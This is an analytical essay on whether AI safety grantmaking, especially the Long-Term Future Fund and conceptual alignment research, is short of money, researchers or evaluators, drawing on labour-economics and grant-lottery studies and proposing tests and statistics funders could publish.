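But the pool was limited only at that bar and at that time. By August 2023, the managers expected enough applications above 2.0 to use the full $7.5 million. Few people can have learned to do alignment research from nothing in nine months, so many of the new applicants must already have been in training or working elsewhere. The earlier lack of applications is therefore weak evidence about how many people could have done the work. It is also unclear whether projects below 2.0 were worth funding, but donors can judge for themselves from the examples in the LTFF's lowest tiers. If they would fund projects like the master's degree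 in conflict and security, the fund had room for their money even in 2021.

### Employers who ask for more when workers are plentiful

A funder with many applicants may also start to expect more of each one. There is good evidence that employers do this. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) examined American job advertisements around the recession that began in 2007 and found that education and experience requirements rose more in states and occupations where the supply of available workers had grown more.

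Their data covered 36.2 million online job advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012. Employers asked for at least a bachelor's degree in about 13% of the 2007 advertisements. That share rose by more than ten percentage points by 2010, then fell as the job market recovered. Within an occupation, a rise of one percentage point in a state's unemployment rate was associated with a rise of 0.6 points in the share of advertisements specifying a degree, and 0.8 points in the share specifying four or more years' experience.

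A recession also changes which firms are hiring and what they need, so this pattern alone doesn't show that employers were taking advantage of having more workers to choose from. Modestino and colleagues therefore compared advertisements by the same firm for the same job title, and the pattern remained. They also used the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year to the labour force for reasons unrelated to the job market. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans. Some veterans might have moved to places where requirements were already rising, so the economists repeated the test using veterans' states of birth to predict where they would live.

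They estimated that the larger number of unemployed workers explained 18% to 25% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. Most of the rise therefore had other causes, and up to two-thirds of it seems to have lasted until at least 2015. But the part explained by unemployment is relevant to complaints about a skills shortage. Equitable Growth's *The U.S. job skills mismatch and up-skilling* argues that the apparent mismatch between workers and jobs came from the larger number of job seekers, not from employers' unmet needs.

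A research fund could make the same mistake. Suppose it can afford 20 grants and receives 50 good applications one year and 100 the next. With more to choose from, the managers begin to require a published paper, which 20 of the 100 applicants have. They then report 20 strong applicants and 80 who lack a track record, even though the number of good applicants has doubled. The LTFF had more applicants and less money in 2023, so its managers had two reasons to raise their requirements. It is hard to test whether they did, because the LTFF's bar was an average of private scores, whereas an advertisement states its requirements.

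### How a shortage of money can reduce later applications

Suppose 60 good researchers apply to a fund that can afford 20 grants, so it rejects 40. Half of those 40 take other jobs, and nobody new enters the field. The next year the fund has money for 60 grants, but only 40 good researchers are still looking for one. The managers will have money left over and will say, correctly, that the number of good applicants is now the limit. But that number fell because the fund had too little money the year before.

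LTFF managers worried about this in 2023. One expected great applications to stop coming eventually if the fund's income stayed so uncertain, although he thought the fund had enough goodwill to last for some months. He also thought it would struggle to hire a new chair unless it could promise that there would be enough money to make the job worthwhile. Without a good chair, the fund would be slower and less attractive to applicants and donors.

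Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* describes how the fund went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023 without managing to stay fast and reliable. The higher bar then slowed it further. Managers held on to applications that fell between the old bar and the new one while they waited for donations or tried to interest other funders. They also deliberated longer over borderline cases, because each grant now meant giving up a better alternative. By September 2023, the median wait was about a month and the average about two months. One person who had applied at the end of April reported emailing twice over four months without an answer.

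Shorter grants would have funded more researchers but given each of them less security. A donor suggested paying people for three months at a time until larger donors arrived, which he thought could support 14 researchers for the price of ten. A manager replied that even a twelve-month grant was hard on someone working alone, and that with three months' pay, many grantees would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities or companies.

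Money can also bring people in. The commenter who blamed FTX for the shortage thought its generous grants had encouraged many people to start projects or join the field, and that these people then overwhelmed the 2023 funding rounds. If so, the FTX money helped create the strong applicants whom other funders later couldn't afford. A little outreach by a funder can have a similar effect. The Infrastructure Fund spent less than a week of staff time on outreach in early 2025. One founder, August Hochman, said this outreach had persuaded her to apply, and the fund gave her organisation $280,265.

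It isn't clear whether the LTFF's applications dried up as its manager had feared. They fell from 90 a month in early 2023 to about 75 a month between May 2023 and March 2024. Some researchers may have given up on a fund that was slow and short of money. But people who had lost FTX funding were looking for a replacement in early 2023, so applications might have fallen anyway.

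## What evidence would separate a shortage of money from a shortage of researchers?

Other kinds of evidence can show what a field is short of better than a count of strong applicants can. The table lists six tests and the result to expect from each if the shortage is of money, good researchers or people to judge proposals.

| Test | Money is short | Good researchers are short | Evaluators are short |
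|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the best refused projects | Nearly as good as the weakest funded ones, with no money left | Clearly worse, with money left | Many good ones that staff barely read, with money left |
| Add money | More research of similar quality | Higher pay, weaker projects or unspent money | Unspent money and longer waits |
| Follow refused applicants | Good projects shrink or stop | Projects disappoint even when someone else pays | Projects do well if another funder has time to look |
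| Draw lots near the bar | Winners do much more good research than losers | Winners do little more than losers | Many winners do well even if the draw extends far below the bar |
| Have a second funder score the same proposals | It also likes many of the refused ones | It also finds few good ones | A slower reading turns up good ones |
| Survey people who didn't apply | Many have good projects but expect to lose | Few have a good project | Many have good projects but gave up on slow or silent funders |

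A field can be short of several things at once, so real results will often be a mixture.

### The best projects a funder refuses

A donor can judge what more money would fund by looking at the projects just below a funder's cutoff. If they are about as good as the ones just above it, more money would fund more work of similar quality, but not if quality drops sharply at the cutoff. For this test, the funder has to describe projects on both sides of the cutoff and report how much money it has left.

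The LTFF came closest to doing this in AI safety. In late 2023, it described ten projects that it had very narrowly rejected for lack of money. Each was a composite of one to three real applications from the previous three months. Together, the projects would have cost $467,000. The most expensive was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research, including work on formal concepts of corrigibility, by someone who had written several well-received posts. Another would have given a doctoral student $100,000, partly to show that several goals can fit the same evidence when an observer sees only part of what happens. These two largely theoretical projects made up about half the total cost.

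The list is some of the best public evidence that a shortage of money held back conceptual alignment research, at least at one fund for a few months. But the evidence is thin, because the managers were asking for donations in the same post and said they had picked some of the most promising applications they refused, not typical ones.

One exchange in the comments is more informative than the examples. A reader suggested listing grants just above the bar, to discourage fewer applicants. Someone who was apparently one of the managers replied that those grants would look much the same, since quality no longer dropped sharply around the bar. We would expect a smooth decline if money were short, and the earlier drop fits the years when the fund couldn't find enough applications it liked.

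The fund fairly regularly offered applicants less than they wanted, but a 20% cut often made the grant less attractive than their other options. Paying 20% less for the same work gives 25% more value for the money, which could easily lift a project over the funding bar. Some applicants who narrowly missed funding may therefore have been good researchers who cost too much, which could be called a shortage of either money or researchers.

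The list that the Long-Term Future Fund published a year later is harder to use because it mixes projects the fund narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly refused. It describes nine projects costing $566,000, and a reader complained that the fund hadn't marked which were which. None of the nine is conceptual alignment research. Theorists may not have applied that year, or their applications may have been easy to accept or easy to refuse.

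All these lists depend on the managers' opinion of their own refusals. A funder can get more independent evidence when unexpected money lets it fund projects further down its ranking. In 2009, the American economic stimulus allowed the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to fund 165 standard grants that it would normally have refused, alongside 458 that met its usual cutoff. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a 2015 comparison by Danthi and colleagues that found no statistically clear difference between the two groups in citations per dollar. That suggests the institute had been refusing good projects for lack of money. But the 165 were not a random sample of the refusals, and officials may have picked the best of them. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there was none.

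Wang's own study is relevant to which rejected projects to look at first. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to approve one proposal against the panel's judgement, because one enthusiast may see merit that is lost in an average score. Wang took 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024 and compared ways of choosing a few for a second chance. The papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with one unusually keen reviewer. Choosing papers by a single keen reviewer worked about as well as choosing at random.

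This is mild evidence against the LTFF's habit of giving a lot of weight to one manager's enthusiasm. It is indirect, because a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan, and a reviewer can give a paper a high score without using up her only golden ticket. Wang could also trace later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

### What new money buys

A donor can also look at what happened the last time a field got more money. Some of that money may have gone to raising pay for people who would have done the research anyway.

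Suppose a field spends its whole budget M on researchers' pay. If it employs L researchers at an annual salary of w, then M = wL. Let ε be the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%, which economists call the elasticity of supply. For small changes, 1% more money then leads to

ε/(1 + ε)% more researchers and 1/(1 + ε)% higher pay.

If ε is 4, because many qualified people are waiting for jobs, 10% more money brings in about 8% more researchers and raises pay by about 2%. If ε is 0.25, the same increase brings in about 2% more researchers and raises pay by about 8%. The budget grows by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on both pay and the number of researchers.

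Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that American science was closer to the low-ε case, in which the number of scientists responds little to pay. Most research spending goes on salaries. Using wage data from a large household survey, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was often related to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so some did less research.

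The recent tripling of Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget would be a good test if someone had tracked how many people its grantees employed, what they earned and where they had worked before. If most of the money went to raises, or to hiring people away from other alignment teams, research would have grown much less than spending.

The answer also depends on how long after a funding increase one looks. The doubling of the NIH's budget raised both pay and employment among biomedical scientists, according to Blume-Kohout and Clack, but the full response took years because a doctorate can take six or more. An economist might have blamed a shortage of scientists after two years but a shortage of money after ten. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) criticises American policy for paying companies to employ more scientists without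 asking whether universities would train them. Training more people is also risky if the money doesn't last. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the NIH's rapid growth and subsequent slowdown caused substantial problems in the market for researchers.

A funder that needs researchers quickly may try to attract people already trained in another field. The economist Kyle Myers estimated what this costs at the NIH, which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. He examined how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the money on offer and with how close the topic was to their earlier work, and from this inferred how much money made up for a change of direction.

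Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in what she studies, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants pay. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. The two estimates measure change differently, but both are very high. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that closeness to a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply far more than money did.

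Myers also checked whether winning a grant changed what scientists did. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed only because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. The published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), is more encouraging about value for money, because targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

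If a call for proposals on corrigibility attracted few mathematicians, that would therefore be weak evidence that few could do the work. Those who already study something close to it would apply, but most of the others would need a much better offer. The dollar figures probably don't apply to mathematicians, because a biomedical scientist may have to re-equip a laboratory and retrain its staff, while a mathematician mainly gives up time and her standing in her old subject. But mathematicians probably also prefer to work on subjects close to their own.

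For established laboratories, more money seems to buy more research of about the same quality. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* finds that better-funded NIH laboratories publish more papers, while the average citation impact of a paper hardly changes. If these laboratories had run out of worthwhile projects, the extra papers would presumably have been worse. But the extra money didn't seem to improve a laboratory's best paper, and in a theoretical field most of the value may come from a few results.

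### What happens to refused applicants

If a shortage of money is holding back good research, researchers who just miss a grant should do much less of it than those who just win one. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, looked for this difference among everyone who applied for the NIH's standard grant between 1980 and 2000. They compared applicants with similar scores on either side of the funding line, as the Dutch study of early-career grants did.

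An NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that researchers would have published about 14 papers without it. A biomedical laboratory is hard to run for five years without funding, so many of the applicants the NIH rejected must have found other money. Jacob and Lefgren think this is a likely explanation for the small effect, because several funders compete to support good researchers.

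Let T be the number of extra papers a grant would produce if the alternative were no money at all, and let s be the share of refused applicants who get equivalent funding elsewhere. The difference between winners and losers is then

measured effect = T × (1 − s).

If a grant produces five extra papers but 80% of rejected applicants find another grant, the measured effect is one paper. The measured effect is the same if rejected applicants find no other funding and a grant produces only one extra paper. Research depends heavily on money in the first case, though another funder usually provides it, while money makes little difference in the second. Jacob and Lefgren's result fits either case, so anyone repeating the test should record what other funding the rejected applicants received.

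A high s still doesn't show that the field has enough money. If the other funder had a fixed budget, it funded the NIH's rejected applicant by refusing someone else, who may never have applied to the NIH and so would not be in the data. The NIH's rejected applicants could therefore do nearly as well as the winners even if the field produced much less research than it could.

A theorist whom the LTFF refused in 2023 had fewer other funders to turn to than a biomedical scientist, so s was probably lower and the refusal may have prevented more research. No AI safety fund appears to have followed up its refused applicants systematically. Someone would have to find out whether they dropped the project, did it unpaid in the evenings, found another funder or took a job. People who didn't know who had won a grant would then have to judge the resulting work.

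The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of risky research through its 1000 Ideas programme. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which the FWF paid for, surveyed funded and rejected applicants and compared their publications. The funded applicants' research became more novel than that of the rejected applicants, in the sense of combining fields in unusual ways, and most of the funded ideas would not have gone ahead without the programme.

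The winners also reported €47.5 million in later grants, compared with the €16.3 million the FWF had spent. The total doesn't show how much they would have raised without the programme, since good researchers raise money anyway. The unfunded group is an imperfect comparison because it includes people whose proposals reviewers had judged too weak.

### Drawing lots near the bar

When a funder draws lots among acceptable proposals, as the British Academy does, the winners and losers should be similar in quality, so any large difference between them afterwards is probably due to the grants. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Health Research Council of New Zealand also use lotteries, though funders usually do so to make choices fairer or cheaper rather than to measure what grants achieve.

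The New Zealand scheme has produced the only randomised results that are easy to find on how winning funding affects a researcher's output. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited 1.06 times as often (interval 0.79 to 1.43).

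Winning may therefore have reduced publications by a third or raised them by nearly 40%. On the website of HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, Philip Clarke, who worked on the trial, calls the results inconclusive. Jacob and Lefgren's 7% is well within the interval. Judging by the interval's width, a trial would need roughly 5,000 researchers to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

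We may learn more from the British Academy's lottery. When its head of research awards spoke at the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*, over 2,000 applications had passed the quality check and entered the draw. A trial is still tracking the outcomes. If they vary as much as New Zealand's, 2,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of about 12%. But the grants are small, so the true effect may be small too.

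Under these schemes, a barely acceptable proposal can beat an excellent one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a funder shouldn't support a proposal while refusing one that is clearly better. This is a real risk at the British Academy, where about 60% of applicants enter the draw. A funder can reduce it by paying for the clear winners and drawing lots only among proposals near the bar. This design is also better for the test, because the proposals near the bar are the ones a slightly larger budget would pay for.

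The FWF's programme also uses a lottery, and evidence suggests that this changes who gets funded. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that applicants' past citations mattered less under the lottery, while signs of novelty in their earlier publications mattered more. The results of funded projects also varied more than those of the FWF's ordinary grants. Around a fifth to a quarter of winners said their project had failed to achieve its original aim, though many said they had learned something useful.

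If conceptual alignment research varies as much, a small lottery could easily mislead a funder. Suppose one project in 30 produces something important. A fund that gives grants to ten of 20 borderline theorists will probably see no important result in either group, and could wrongly conclude that it had run out of good researchers. Even in a larger lottery, a small difference between the groups would be ambiguous, because the losers might have found other money, and the funder would have to ask them whether they had.

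### A second opinion on the same proposals

Two funders could score the same proposals without seeing each other's decisions. If both think a refused project deserves support, it was more likely refused for a shortage of money than for a lack of merit. If they disagree, one of them may be missing good projects.

Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch another batch and count how many have marks. If one funder picks *a* good proposals, the other picks *b* and they agree on *m*, then

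estimated number of good proposals = a × b / m.

Suppose two funders each pick 20 proposals from the same 200 and agree on eight. The estimated number of good proposals is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50. Together the funders picked 32 of these, so they would both have missed the other 18. Each funder would have recognised about 40% of the good proposals.

This estimate works only if the funders seldom pick bad proposals and don't overlook the same good ones. If both chose at random, they would agree on about two proposals, and the formula would give an estimate of 200 good proposals, the whole pool, however many were actually good. If both overlooked theorists, they would agree more often and the estimate would be too low.

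Choosing at random is an extreme case, but grant panels are noisy enough to make this a real problem. Graves and colleagues, cited by Wang, estimated that 59% of 620 funded Australian health proposals would sometimes have missed out on funding with different reviewers. In a Swiss competition, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted to fund them. Some of these may have been excellent, but one favourable vote out of several is weak evidence of that.

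A fund could check whether it is short of evaluators by giving some refused applications a longer second reading. It could take 30 that its staff refused after an hour and pay a specialist to spend ten hours on each. It should mix in some applications it accepted, so that the specialist doesn't know which ones were refused. If she would support half of the refused applications, the fund was losing good projects because its staff were rushed. If she would support only one, hiring more staff to read applications would achieve little.

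AI may have made this test harder. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that as AI writing tools have spread, the share of proposals for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships scoring below the 70% quality threshold has fallen from about 20% in earlier years to about 5%. If those shares apply to the totals for 2024 and 2025, the number of proposals above the threshold rose from about 8,300 to about 16,200. If two funders agree that thousands of unfunded proposals are good, they could mostly be responding to how well the proposals are written.

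AI safety funders already have much of the data for this test. Lightcone Commons may have evaluated some applications that the LTFF had already scored, and several of the Alignment Project's funders may have scored the same theoretical proposals. No one has published such pairs of scores, but anonymized pairs would show how often funders agree about conceptual work and whether they agree less about it than about experiments.

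### Asking people who didn't apply

None of the tests so far covers people who never apply anywhere. To find them, a researcher needs a list of people who could plausibly do the work. For conceptual alignment research, the list might include people with recent doctorates in logic, learning theory and decision theory, and former students of alignment training programmes. It would miss some promising people with unusual backgrounds, but it would be much broader than any fund's applicant pool.

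The survey could take its questions from those economists use to find discouraged borrowers. It would ask whether the person had a project last year that needed money, how much it would have cost, why she didn't apply, what she did instead and the lowest pay she would accept. If most people had no project in mind, or were already doing something they preferred, a bigger grant budget wouldn't help much in the short run. If many had a project but thought they had no chance of getting a grant, a fund could attract them by publishing its acceptance rate for relevant applications.

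People who haven't applied for a grant can easily claim to have a good idea, so the researcher could pay a random sample of them to write a one-page outline. A fund's assessors would then score the outlines alongside equally short summaries of real applications, without knowing which were which. That would show whether the people who stay away are better or worse than those who apply.

Answers about pay are also unreliable, because people may not know what they would do until they get an offer. Myers avoided this by studying which grants scientists applied for. A fund could do something similar by inviting 200 people to apply. It would offer half of them, chosen at random, a stipend of $80,000 and the other half $150,000. If the higher stipend attracted many more good proposals, low pay had been keeping able people away. If the only extra proposals it attracted were weak, the fund could go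 back to the lower stipend.

### What is missing for conceptual alignment research

For AI safety as a whole, the best data are about projects that narrowly missed a grant, including the LTFF's lists and the 58 projects that a reviewer at grantmaking.ai endorsed but the fund didn't pay for. Total spending is also fairly well known, but there seems to be no matching series for researchers' pay or numbers. Nobody appears to have published results from a lottery among AI safety proposals or from a survey of people who could have applied but didn't.

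There is even less evidence for conceptual alignment research. The LTFF's refused project on corrigibility is a composite and may not describe any one person. The Corrigibility Research Fund would be a good place to start collecting more evidence, because it refused only roughly 100 applicants in its first round. Someone could reread all their proposals and write to each of them a year later.

Lotteries are less promising, because the field is too small to give a statistically clear result. Even if a fund drew lots among every borderline theorist for several years, its sample would probably be smaller than that of New Zealand's trial, which was inconclusive. Funders would probably learn more for the same money from careful rereading, individual follow-up and a survey.

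### Figures that funders could publish cheaply

Some funders already routinely publish useful figures. FWF (2026) reports that at its March board meeting it decided on 682 applications and approved 178, or 26.1%. It awarded €101 million of the €476 million requested, or 21.3%. Its figures for the April meeting include the average time to a decision (FWF, 2026). In its response to the evaluation of 1000 Ideas (FWF, *1000 Ideas Evaluation*), it also plans to monitor whether it can find enough reviewers.

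A small AI safety fund could publish most of the following from records it already keeps, pooling several rounds where a single one would identify people:

- applications and separate applicants at each stage, with conceptual alignment research counted on its own
- the money that applicants asked for, the money awarded and the money left over
- the bar, and how many applications scored just above and just below it
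- the total cost of the refused projects that managers would have funded with a larger budget
- the median wait, and how many applications staff refused or postponed because they had no time to assess them
- what refused applicants did next, from a short email a year later
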